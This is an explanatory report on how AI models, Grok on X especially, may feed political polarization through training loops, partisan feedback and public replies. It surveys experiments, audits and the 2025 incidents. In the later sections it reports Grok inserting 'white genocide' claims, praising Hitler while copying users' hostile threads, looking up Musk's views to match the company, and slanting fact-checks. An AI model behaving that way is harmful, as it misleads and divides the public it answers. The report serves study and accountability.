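An assistant can also favor one side when it talks to everybody. Suppose *k* is 1, but each round of training adds a slant of 0.07 toward the upper end of the scale. The assistant learns from its own slanted output, so the slant builds up to 0.07 / (1 − *s*), or 0.10 when *s* is 0.3. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the same expression is an upper limit on accumulated bias in a related setting, where earlier models labeled some of the data in a growing pool.

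With a *β* of 0.3, both camps end up 0.043 higher than they would without the slant. The gap between them stays the same, just as the AI's neutral point did not affect the gap in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model.

The result depends on both camps responding to the slant in the same way. The next table shows what happens if the lower camp ignores the slant, or moves away from it as far as the upper camp moves toward it. In every row, both camps still accept the part of the answer that reflects their own views, and the innate gap is 0.4.

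| Response to a slant of 0.10 | Lower camp | Upper camp | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slant | 0.353 | 0.647 | 0.500 | 0.295 |
| Both camps follow it | 0.396 | 0.690 | 0.543 | 0.295 |
| Lower camp ignores it | 0.358 | 0.685 | 0.521 | 0.326 |
| Lower camp backs away | 0.321 | 0.679 | 0.500 | 0.358 |

With backlash, average opinion doesn't move, but the gap between the camps becomes wider than the 0.32 it would be without an assistant. A survey that tracked only average opinion would show no effect. If one camp is merely indifferent, the gap still rises slightly above 0.32.

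Real distortions may combine slant with exaggeration. In the simulations by Akbar and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout shifted every opinion toward keeping the roads, which is close to a pure slant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated mainly on the roads side, where a mild 0.35 came across as 0.24. If an opinion of 0.65 came across unchanged, the average of the two opinions would fall from 0.50 to 0.445, and the distance between them would grow from 0.30 to 0.41.

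Akbar and colleagues also found that stubbornness limits how far a slant can shift a group's opinions. When almost nobody was stubborn, the groups should have agreed on 0.50. They ended up at 0.50 and 0.44 with the two GPT models, whose errors on the two sides largely canceled out, but at 0.15 with Claude and 0.01 with Llama. When some residents were stubborn, opinions stayed close to the Friedkin-Johnsen model's predictions with every language model they used.

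### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers one issue at a time, but an assistant could exaggerate the division over immigration while softening the one over trade. It also reduces each message to a number. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) points out that such numerical models don't directly account for a message's content or framing. Two answers with the same position on the scale could therefore have different effects. An insulting answer, for example, could increase dislike between the camps without changing *g*.

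The calculation also holds the network fixed. But if people consult the assistant instead of arguing with the other camp, *c* rises. If it rose from 0.8 to 0.9, a faithful assistant would leave the gap at 0.86 of the innate gap, compared with 0.80 before the assistant arrived.

People may also leave the platform. Suppose the innate opinions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one camp and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other. If the two most moderate people leave, the gap between the camps' average innate opinions rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Nobody has changed their mind, but the next version of the assistant learns from a more divided platform.

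Because the equations are linear, they have at most one stable end point, and the starting position doesn't affect it. But in models where users choose among outputs, such as the one by Wei and colleagues, an early lead can determine which view takes over.

Both *k* and the slant can change between versions. An operator can change them within minutes by rewriting the assistant's instructions, without retraining. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a slant in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion to a single guideline in X's prompt. Hardt proves that when conditions keep changing, retraining still erases the first model's influence as long as feedback stays below a fixed limit, but the loop may have no end point. If an operator changes the instructions more often than the loop can settle, the gap at any moment depends on both the latest instructions and the remaining effects of earlier ones.

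## Training experiments with partisan text and partisan feedback

Researchers can measure how far a model exaggerates or slants what it learns by training copies of it on different political text, or on ratings from different audiences, and comparing what the copies write. These experiments cover the first step in the loop, from posts and ratings to the assistant. None used Grok, and most used models far smaller than current assistants.

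### Who writes the posts

A small minority of users writes most of the political text on a platform. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that a tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of that group's tweets about national politics. The most prolific political tweeters were also more likely than other users to call themselves very liberal or very conservative. The mix of users has changed since Twitter became X, but if the imbalance is still anywhere near that size, a model trained on political posts learns almost entirely from unusually engaged people. As in the earlier five-person example, this can make the two camps look further apart in the training text than they are.

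A developer can add to the imbalance by favoring popular posts. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) drew on a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023, of which only about 3 percent had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined.

### What models pick up from partisan text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early experiment. The researchers gave extra training to two older models, RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. They used text from news sites and Reddit, with separate left-leaning, center and right-leaning collections from each source. They then gave the models the 62 statements of the political compass test, which scores social and economic views from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right).

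Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit forums moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small. Reddit text changed that score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. These averages probably understate the typical shift, because movements in opposite directions seem to have partly canceled out. The 6-point shift from the left-leaning forums would alone contribute 2 points to an average over three collections, more than the 1.60 reported for Reddit.

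Feng and colleagues also compared text from before and after Donald Trump's rise. In most cases, training on the newer text left RoBERTa further from the political center than training on the older text did, so a model can reflect a change in how divided its sources are. But they removed hateful text before training, and a developer might filter less strictly. RoBERTa can't hold a conversation, so they scored its political leaning from the probabilities it gave to words such as "agree" and "oppose".

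The kind of text used for training matters as well as its politics. *Qbias* (2023) fine-tuned models on partisan news. When asked to complete "Donald Trump is a", the right-leaning model produced "hero" and the left-leaning model produced "fraud". Headlines worked better than other news text, probably because articles often quote people the writer disagrees with. People on X also quote their opponents, often to mock them, so a model trained on one camp's posts would pick up some of the other camp's language too.

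### Training on popular posts

Xing and colleagues tested how training on popular posts affects a model. They further trained four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on one of two sets of tweets. The "junk" set contained tweets shorter than 30 tokens with more than 500 interactions. The control set contained tweets longer than 100 tokens with no interactions. Each set had only about 1.2 million tokens. A short round of instruction tuning followed.

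The junk tweets did more damage than the control tweets. Llama 3 8B answered 77.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly before the experiment, 72.1 percent after training on the control tweets and 57.2 percent after training on the junk. On a personality questionnaire, its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 out of 100 to 39.7 with the control tweets and 75.7 with the junk. Its agreeableness score fell from 75.6 to 64.3 with the junk and hardly changed with the control tweets.

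A less agreeable assistant might write more hostile replies, which could increase affective polarization, but the evidence for this is weak. The psychopathy score did not rise steadily with the amount of junk, and was 29.4 when half the tweets were junk. When the researchers defined junk by the quality of the content instead, agreeableness rose with more junk, from 70.6 to 82.0. They didn't test political views, so the experiment can't show whether popular posts make a model more partisan.

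### Repeated training on a model's own political text

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a political slant grows when a model trains on its own writing. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of every article by continuing it in short blocks, and the researchers trained the next model on those versions. They repeated this for ten rounds and used a classifier to label the articles.

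Although the original articles were balanced, 53.7 percent of the articles written by the first fine-tuned model were right-leaning. That share peaked at 67.6 percent in the sixth round and then leveled off. Center articles stayed at about a third, so left-leaning ones almost disappeared. GPT-2 wrote hardly any left-leaning articles even before fine-tuning, which may explain why the shift was to the right. The researchers also generated the text without any random choice of words, which is the extreme case of the low temperature setting that removed a large minority within a few rounds in an earlier example.

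Two remedies worked. After ten rounds, the right-leaning share was 41.9 percent when every round included 10 percent real articles, and 42.7 percent when the researchers kept all earlier data, including the original articles. A third remedy, training much longer on each round's text, delayed the drift but made the writing worse.

Adding real articles corrects a model's slant only if the articles themselves are politically balanced. In another test, the first model trained only on center articles. With 10 percent real articles in each round, all from center outlets, the center share rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent. Wang, Wu and colleagues count this as amplification, but the model moved toward its human data, as it had in the balanced test. It covered 56 percent of the distance to 100 percent center, compared with 58 percent of the distance to an even three-way split in the balanced test. Hardt's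 formula gives 65 percent for the same share of human text.

The researchers also argue that bias and declining text quality have different causes, because changes in the two correlated with largely different neurons in the model. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 correlated with bias, 1,033 with quality and 389 with both. That overlap is close to the roughly 364 neurons expected by chance if the two sets were unrelated, but it doesn't identify what causes either change.

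#### Newer models and a changing audience

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, ran a similar experiment with newer models and a simulated change of audience. In each round, the model continued passages from left-leaning and right-leaning news articles, and the next version trained on those continuations. To imitate left-leaning users losing interest, the researchers cut the left-leaning share of the passages from 40 to 22 percent over three rounds. (One passage in the paper gives the starting proportions the other way round.)

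Each time, the researchers either continued training the previous model or restarted from the original one. For comparison, they trained other copies on real articles in the same changing proportions. The table shows the share of right-leaning continuations in a test with half its passages from each side, so a neutral model would score about 50 percent.

| Llama 3.1 8B | At the start | After three rounds |
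|---|---|---|
| Own text, training continued | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Real articles, training continued | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Own text, restarted each round | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Real articles, restarted each round | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Training the model on its own text increased its slant by about 12 points when training continued, but by only 4 when it restarted. The changing audience had a smaller effect. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0 to 70.6 percent even when the researchers reused the same passages every round, compared with 74.0 percent when the audience changed.

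Keeping old data only slowed the drift in this experiment. The most effective remedy for the drift in news text was to generate several continuations of each passage, keep those that were fluent and close in content to the real article, and select more from the left-leaning passages. This would be harder for an assistant answering a new question, since there is no existing answer to compare with.

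Both studies found a drift to the right, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they used the same archive of news articles from 2012 to 2018 and the same type of classifier. GPT-2's articles were also largely incoherent by the tenth round, so the classifier was judging text quite unlike the articles it had learned from. Llama's text deteriorated much less.

#### When traits do not grow

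More recent work suggests that such drift does not usually happen. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven nonpolitical traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then repeatedly trained them on their own output. When each round restarted from the original model and trained it only to imitate the previous model's text, the traits usually stayed the same or faded. The researchers counted a trait as growing if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which happened in only 12 of 270 trials in one set that used free-form documents.

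The exceptions were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started with 24 examples but died out when they started with 26, and it did not grow in any of ten repeats of the 24-example run with new random seeds. Growth also tended to ruin the writing, and one model ended up producing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer in a pair over the other. They always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's, as if users kept preferring the newest version. When each round of training continued from the last, traits grew reliably and the text stayed fairly coherent. Restarting each round from the original model mostly prevented that growth.

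The effect of preference training also depends on what the preferences reward. When Wang, Cai and colleagues rewarded only fluency, the slant did not grow with continued training, and the right-leaning share went from 63.1 to 61.3 percent.

A developer who tracks only general ability could easily miss a growing slant. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained a model on synthetic text and tested how well it identified people's occupations from their biographies. A measure of unequal treatment of men and women reached 14 to 20 points, compared with roughly 11 to 13 when the model trained on human text. This measure generally rose before the model's score on a general knowledge test fell significantly.

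### Feedback from two political audiences

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether ratings from politically different audiences make models diverge. They trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one with an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other with the reverse. The audiences' opinions came from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions with the answers of each party's supporters.

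For each of 500 questions on which the parties differed strongly, the untrained model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the survey's options. Fifty simulated users then compared the answers. Each user preferred an answer with the option most popular in that user's party and rejected one with the least popular option. The researchers used these pairs for direct preference optimization, then tested both copies on 160 new questions with large partisan differences, without telling the models anything about the person asking.

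Törnberg and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three models. On average, the two copies of a model chose different answers on 40.9 percent of the new questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, and 12.1 percent for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats than the other copy's answers.

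The copies were closer politically than these percentages suggest. The researchers measured each answer's partisan margin, which is its support among Democrats minus that among Republicans. An answer that 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans choose has a margin of 0.20. Judging from the figures they used to calibrate a later simulation, the copies' average margins differed by only 0.024 to 0.045. Many of the differing answers must therefore have had similar margins or gone against the expected direction. Some may have differed by chance, which the study can't rule out because it didn't include pairs of copies trained separately on the same audience.

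#### How strong the feedback was

The researchers deliberately made the contrast strong by using 90–10 audiences and having every simulated user agree with their party's majority. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans would answer yes to a question. Every simulated Democrat then prefers yes and every simulated Republican prefers no, so the mostly Democratic audience favors yes 90 percent of the time and the mostly Republican audience 10 percent. If each simulated user had answered like a randomly chosen member of their party, the figures would have been 66 and 34 percent, a difference of 32 points instead of 80.

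Results also depended on how strongly the researchers trained the models. With a third of the learning rate and one pass through the data instead of two, the Qwen copies differed on only 3.1 percent of questions and the Mistral copies on only 3.8 percent. Companies don't publish how strongly they train on user ratings, so we can't assume either setting matches a real assistant's training.

#### Issues the feedback never mentioned

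Political feedback on one subject can change a model's answers on another. Törnberg and colleagues removed all questions on one of four subjects from training, then tested the models on that subject. Averaged over the four subjects, the Qwen copies still differed on 39.8 percent of questions, or 33.7 percent when the instructions were worded differently. The copies kept from about two thirds to more than four fifths of their original political distance.

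The other models were less consistent. Mistral's answers shifted in the expected political direction mainly on economic policy and welfare, while the direction of GPT-OSS's shift varied with the subject and the wording. The foreign policy test had only eight questions. X users' ratings of answers about immigration could also change what Grok writes about taxes, but these results aren't enough to predict the direction.

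### Pooling feedback

A developer can prevent much of the divergence by mixing feedback from different audiences. Törnberg and colleagues tested this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population.

| Share of feedback from the general population | Difference in party make-up between the two audiences | Questions with different answers |
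|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 points | 31.9% |
| 25% | 60 points | 21.3% |
| 50% | 40 points | 16.9% |
| 75% | 20 points | 10.0% |
| 100% | 0 points | 3.8% |

Both audiences came from the same population at that point, so the remaining 3.8 percent is a rough measure of how much copies can differ by chance.

The researchers ran each setting only once, and a related test shows how uncertain the individual figures are. With unpooled feedback, the copies differed on 20.6 percent of questions when 10 simulated users rated each copy, 26.9 percent with 20 users and 32.9 percent with 50. The first row of the pooling test also used unpooled feedback from 20 users, so it should match the 26.9 percent, but it is 5 points higher. Going from 10 to 50 users raised the figure by about 12 points, roughly two and a half times this discrepancy. Full pooling had a much larger effect, lowering the figure by 28 points.

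A developer that pools ratings still has to decide whose opinions the assistant should learn. If it pools them as they arrive, the most active raters have the most influence, just as the most active writers do in the posts. Pooling across companies would be even harder, since they have commercial reasons to keep their data private and please their own users.

### Whether people choose assistants by politics

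Audiences can make assistants diverge only if people with different politics choose different ones. Michael Heseltine and colleagues tested whether people do so in a companion experiment, which Törnberg and colleagues summarize. The 1,884 American participants evaluated answers from four AI systems and later chose one of the systems for a task that paid for accuracy. Some participants saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels.

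Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. This partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one, so paying participants for accuracy did not remove it. Seventy-one percent of participants returned to a model they had previously preferred, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice among four. The estimates used in the simulation imply return rates of about 65 percent with neutral labels and 77 percent with brand names. Habit may explain this, but people may also return to an assistant because they think it gives better answers.

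People seem more likely to choose an assistant that shares their politics when its politics are obvious. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) gave participants a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot, and most recognized which was which. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8 percent of liberals and 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

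These results suggest that the 90–10 audiences are more partisan than those of today's general-purpose assistants. If two equally popular assistants had a partisan gap of 19.9 points, one audience would be about 60 percent Democratic and the other about 40 percent. The pooling test with 75 percent shared feedback had the same 20-point difference, and its copies differed on 10 percent of questions. The fact-checking bots' audiences would be 71 and 15 percent liberal, a difference of 56 points, assuming equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and no moderates.

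### Choice and training combined

Törnberg and colleagues combined the two processes in a simulation with 5,000 users and four AI models. The users' opinions lie between −1 and 1, mostly around −0.4 and 0.4, and never change. The AI models start near 0 with small random differences. In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own opinion, and each model then moves toward the average feedback from its audience. A weaker force pulls it back toward neutral:

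next position = position + 0.05 × (audience average − position) − 0.01 × position

Whether the models drift apart depends on how strongly politics affects users' choices. The main simulation sets this sensitivity to 4. In a rough calculation from the published equations, a model slightly to the right of the others, which are near 0, then attracts an audience about 1.65 times as far to the right as itself. Each round, feedback moves the model outward by about 3 percent of its distance from 0 and the neutral force pulls it back by 1 percent, so the gap between it and the others grows by about 2 percent. With a sensitivity of 2, the audience is only 0.82 times as far to the right as the model, and the gap shrinks by about 2 percent per round. The gap stays constant at a sensitivity of about 2.9.

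The companion experiment corresponds to sensitivities between about 1 and 4, a range that includes that point. The range is wide because the same choices could come from people who react strongly to small differences between assistants or weakly to larger ones. Törnberg and colleagues therefore describe a transition region and do not predict that real assistants will drift apart. If people tend to return to the same assistant, division can grow in a borderline case.

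In a "shuffled feedback" check, users chose models as before, but the researchers randomly reassigned their feedback before the models learned from it. The differences between models largely disappeared, so sorting alone was not enough to produce them, and the models also had to learn from their own audiences. Pooling the feedback had a similar effect, and a stronger pull toward neutral reduced the differences.

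The experiments don't show whether people would notice the differences that partisan feedback creates. Participants in the companion experiment chose among existing commercial systems, not among the copies trained on partisan feedback. If those copies seemed alike to users, the process would stop after the first round.

### Rival assistants and one shared assistant

The simulation models division between assistants, but Grok is a single assistant on a platform that both camps use. If Grok learns from both camps' ratings, their feedback is already partly pooled. If most of the raters then came from one camp, they would tend to give Grok a slant. That slant would not by itself widen the gap between readers who respond to it in the same way.

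One assistant can still divide its users by giving each camp different answers. In Törnberg and colleagues' test with feedback labeled by party, described earlier, a single Mistral model often changed its answers when the stated party changed, although Mistral's separately trained copies had differed the least. A single Qwen model hardly changed its answers, although Qwen's copies had differed the most. Companies that personalize their assistants could therefore reduce the differences between assistants but still divide users through private answers that outsiders can't compare. The researchers ran this test only once per model.

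A company can limit both kinds of division by giving ratings less weight. According to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its assistant too agreeable and said it would rely less on short-term feedback in future training. For Grok, the balance between the two kinds of division depends on who uses X. If one camp moved to another platform with its own assistant, X would no longer pool both camps' feedback, and Grok's situation would be closer to the one in the simulation.

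## Observations and audits of Grok on X

The training experiments did not take place on a live platform. Researchers have been able to observe a real assistant in public since March 2025, when X began letting users summon Grok by tagging it in a post. Their data mainly cover the second step of the loop, which is what the assistant writes and how many people see it. The data also include some evidence about where Grok's answers come from, but very little about whether readers change their minds.

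### How often people call Grok

Three groups sampled these exchanges in 2025. Migliarini and colleagues, who recorded the Nigerian thread described earlier, searched for Grok's replies from March to early October and rebuilt the conversation above each one. This gave them 182,707 conversations containing about 1.1 million posts. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, collected up to 500 English-language exchanges a day between mid-August and mid-November, for a total of 41,735. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 request-reply pairs in many languages from the first three months.

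Mei and colleagues also found that users tagged Grok in an average of about 23,200 posts an hour and that Grok posted about 13,100 replies, or roughly 557,000 calls and 314,000 replies a day. They report that 62 percent of calls got a reply, slightly more than these averages imply. In the last week of August, calls rose to about a million a day, possibly because of a promotional video on Grok's account that received more than 78 million views.

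People usually bring Grok into a conversation already under way. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, four fifths of the requests were replies to existing posts, and the typical request came about five hours after the thread began. Grok then answered within three minutes. About 77 percent of the users in the sample called Grok only once, but this overstates the share of one-time users, because a sample includes only some of a frequent user's calls.

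### What people ask for

Politics is the most common subject, though most exchanges are about something else. Bobek and colleagues found it in 38 percent of the exchanges they studied, just ahead of entertainment at 35.5 percent. Mei and colleagues found political topics in 37 percent of conversations. The ten most frequent topics in Migliarini and colleagues' data included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities.

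Migliarini and colleagues conclude from the topics and from examples that users often treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarizing debates, but they did not count how often this happens. Mei and colleagues did count it, using ten roles they defined by closely reading 1,002 conversations. They had one of Google's Gemini models assign a single role to each exchange. On a test set, the model agreed well with human coders, with a kappa of 0.76 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

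| Role | What happens | Share of exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The user wants information | 34.6% |
| Advocate | The user wants support for a position | 19.4% |
| Adversary | The user argues against Grok | 12.2% |
| Truth arbiter | The user wants a ruling on a disputed claim | 11.2% |
| Six other roles | For example, creative partner or source of inside information about X | about 23% |

Grok acts as an arbiter in about one exchange in nine, and people ask it to back them up more often than to judge. Both sides of a thread get the same text when it judges a dispute, but when it supports one side, it gives that side new arguments. If both camps collect such support, Grok's output as a whole can be more divided than the opinions of the people who asked for it.

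Mei and colleagues grouped users by their profile descriptions and found that politically engaged users asked Grok for support more often than others. The advocate role accounted for 31.4 percent of exchanges in a group concerned with political identity and 30.5 percent in a group of patriotic and conservative users. The conservative group also argued against Grok more than average, in 16.9 percent of exchanges.

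Grok doesn't always give people the support they ask for. Mei and colleagues saw little flattery in the conversations they read. Grok often defended its answers when users objected, and apologized and changed its position when it found a mistake. Mei and colleagues based this impression on reading and did not measure a rate. Users can also get a one-sided result from accurate answers by choosing which questions to ask. One person asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people mentioned in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book.

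### How many people see the replies

Most of Grok's replies get very few views. Mei and colleagues checked them after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer and three quarters had no likes. The posts that started the same conversations had a median of 39,304 views. Bobek and colleagues report a median of 44 views per Grok reply.

Migliarini and colleagues found an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply, compared with 0.78 in the data of Mei and colleagues. The search by Migliarini and colleagues probably picked up busier threads, and they acknowledge that their method may favor active or controversial ones. Their more useful comparison is within threads, where Grok's posts received about 8 percent fewer likes and 37 percent fewer replies than people's posts. Grok may get fewer replies because it settles arguments, or just because people see little point in answering a machine.

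A few replies reach many more people than most do. In Mei and colleagues' data, replies averaged 147 views, seven times the median. At about 204,000 English replies a day, that is roughly 30 million views a day.

For the typical user of X, though, the weight given to Grok (*β* in the earlier calculation) must be small. Suppose it is 0.01 and peer contraction is 0.8. If Grok gave everyone the same answer, the gap would settle at 0.792 of the innate gap instead of 0.800. If Grok doubled the division in what people post, the gap would settle at 0.805. Public replies could still have a larger effect on the people who call Grok, who are unusually active. More than three quarters of them had posted at least 1,000 times.

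### How much of the platform's text Grok writes

The traffic figures allow a rough estimate of the own-output share, *s*. Grok's 314,000 daily replies are about 0.09 percent of the 350 million daily posts reported in SpaceX's prospectus. That total is for a later date and includes reposts and interactions with Grok, so Grok's share of newly written posts must be higher. If only a tenth of the total were new posts, Grok would write about 0.9 percent of them. If its replies averaged 100 tokens and other posts averaged 30, it would write about 3 percent of the text. The one-tenth figure and the token counts are guesses, chosen to give a fairly high estimate.

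Even 3 percent would make little difference in the earlier calculation. An assistant that exaggerates the division in its data by a factor of 1.20 would have an effective factor of 1.21 once it also learned from its own replies, still below the threshold of 1.25.

Grok's own posts could make up a much larger share of the data a developer actually uses. Migliarini and colleagues flagged 366 of Grok's replies as toxic, which they report as 0.09 percent of all its replies. This implies that Grok wrote about 400,000 of the 1.1 million posts in their collection. If a developer fine-tuned a model on threads like these without removing Grok's posts, those posts would make up more than a third of the data. Private conversations and synthetic data could add to that share.

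### Grok as a fact-checker

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests sent between February and September 2025 to Grok or to Perplexity, another company's assistant that also answers on X. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two assistants. The share for Grok was higher in the samples of Bobek and colleagues (17.8 percent) and Mei and colleagues (21.7 percent), probably because these studies define a fact-check differently.

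People who request fact-checks from Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true for Perplexity. This sorting in actual use is consistent with the choice experiment in the previous section.

Members of both parties more often ask about posts by Republicans, and both assistants are more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that earlier research found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters. If Grok simply sided with the users who call on it, who are mostly Republican, it would probably be lenient toward Republican posts. The finding doesn't entirely rule out flattery, since a Republican may question a Republican's post because it looks false.

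When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 percent of the time. In 13.6 percent of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. A Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity could therefore get opposite verdicts on about one post in seven. These contradictions would widen the gap between the parties if each assistant tended to err in favor of its own users, but if they are haphazard, they mislead people without dividing them by party.

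Renault and colleagues also compared the ratings with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with the humans on 54.5 percent and Perplexity on 57.7 percent, while the humans agreed with each other on 64.0 percent. With so few posts, each figure could be off by several points. Versions of Grok accessed through its API, the interface that lets other software use the model, did better than the bot on X and came close to the level of agreement among humans. Some of the bot's errors may therefore come from how X deploys the model, such as the instructions it gets or the posts it reads before answering. The difference also means that tests through the API may not show how Grok behaves on the platform.

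### AI-written Community Notes

X has other AI-written text besides Grok's replies. In Community Notes, X's fact-checking program, volunteers write short corrections to posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Community Notes are slow to appear. Bobek and colleagues studied posts that people had asked Grok about and found that the first helpful note typically came 21 hours after the post. In 86 percent of the cases with a helpful note, someone had asked Grok about the post before the note appeared. Only 4.9 percent of the posts received any note, including notes that X did not display.

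Grok may have drawn people away from Community Notes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. They estimated the trend from only three months of data, so something else could explain the decline. Bobek and colleagues found no clear link between the number of Grok requests about a post and its chance of receiving a helpful note, but volunteers could still have lost interest in the program as a whole.

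In September 2025, AI systems began writing notes. In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts over the first seven months. Their share of new notes rose from 0.2 percent in September to 12.7 percent in March. The number of human notes remained fairly stable, so at that stage the AI accounts seemed to add to people's work instead of replacing it. In February 2026, X also introduced notes that AI drafts and volunteers improve, as Engadget reported in *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

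The AI share of the notes that readers see grew faster. It averaged 11 percent in December and about 18 percent in early January, according to Indicator. A public tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows a peak of 59 percent on May 5, 2026, and a later weekly average of 54 percent.

X displays AI notes more often than human notes because they more often win approval from both political sides. It displayed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes, and the difference was larger for notes on politics, at 15.8 and 5.7 percent. A note that most raters like can stay hidden if its support comes mainly from one side. This selection favors text that both sides accept, the same condition that let compromise spread in the earlier models of curation. A model trained on the displayed notes would probably have a lower exaggeration factor than one trained on whatever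 gets the most likes.

AI accounts can only submit Community Notes that call a post misleading. If these notes fall mostly on one party's posts, its supporters may see them as an attack. Many false posts also get no visible note. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that 93.1 percent of the false claims it examined about the 2026 midterm elections had none, The Straits Times reported in *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

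A few accounts write most of the AI notes. Indicator reported in 2026 that eight bots wrote half of the notes and that a small group of hobbyists and researchers controlled them. By October, X itself ran the six dominant AI writers, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but X now writes many of the candidate notes.

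### The incidents of May and July 2025

Two public failures show how quickly an operator can change what an assistant writes. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. xAI, as the company was then called, said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's instructions that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

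On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily disabled the bot. In its apology on July 12, the company blamed an update to the software around the model, which had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. One instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to reinforce views that users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech, instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

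By this account, the instructions made Grok imitate the thread, much of which users had written. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, so new training did not trigger the outburst. Training still played a part, because a model can fluently imitate extremist posts only if it has learned from similar text, though that text need not have come from X.

Imitation also occurs in ordinary use. Migliarini and colleagues read the 366 toxic replies and found that users had usually asked Grok to play a character or written in a hostile style that Grok copied. Their software flagged no attacks on people's identity, even though the collection includes July 2025. They warn that moderators may have removed the worst replies before collection, so 0.09 percent is a minimum.

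A third problem became known that same month, shortly after the release of Grok 4. xAI explained on July 15 that when people asked the model for its surname, it searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and repeated it. In this small, documented case, people spread something Grok had written, and search returned it to Grok within days, without any retraining. The company also said that when asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI changed Grok's instructions to stop both behaviors.

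These explanations come from the company, which had an interest in blaming a faulty instruction instead of the model. With the published instructions, however, outsiders could test how much a single line changes Grok's replies.

### The audit of "Explain this post"

Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions for Grok to recreate "Explain this post", the button on X that asks Grok for background on a post. They selected 78 posts about abortion from a 2016 research collection, half pro-choice and half pro-life, with no more than one from any account. They gave each post to Grok 4.1 Fast through the API, along with the instructions and access to search. They collected five answers per post, each consisting of three one-sentence claims, and GPT-5.4 labeled the resulting 1,170 claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

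For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post's position and 4 percent opposed it. The researchers estimate the difference in support, which they call the support bias, at 24 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 9 to 38. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts more often than pro-life ones, by an estimated 4 percentage points.

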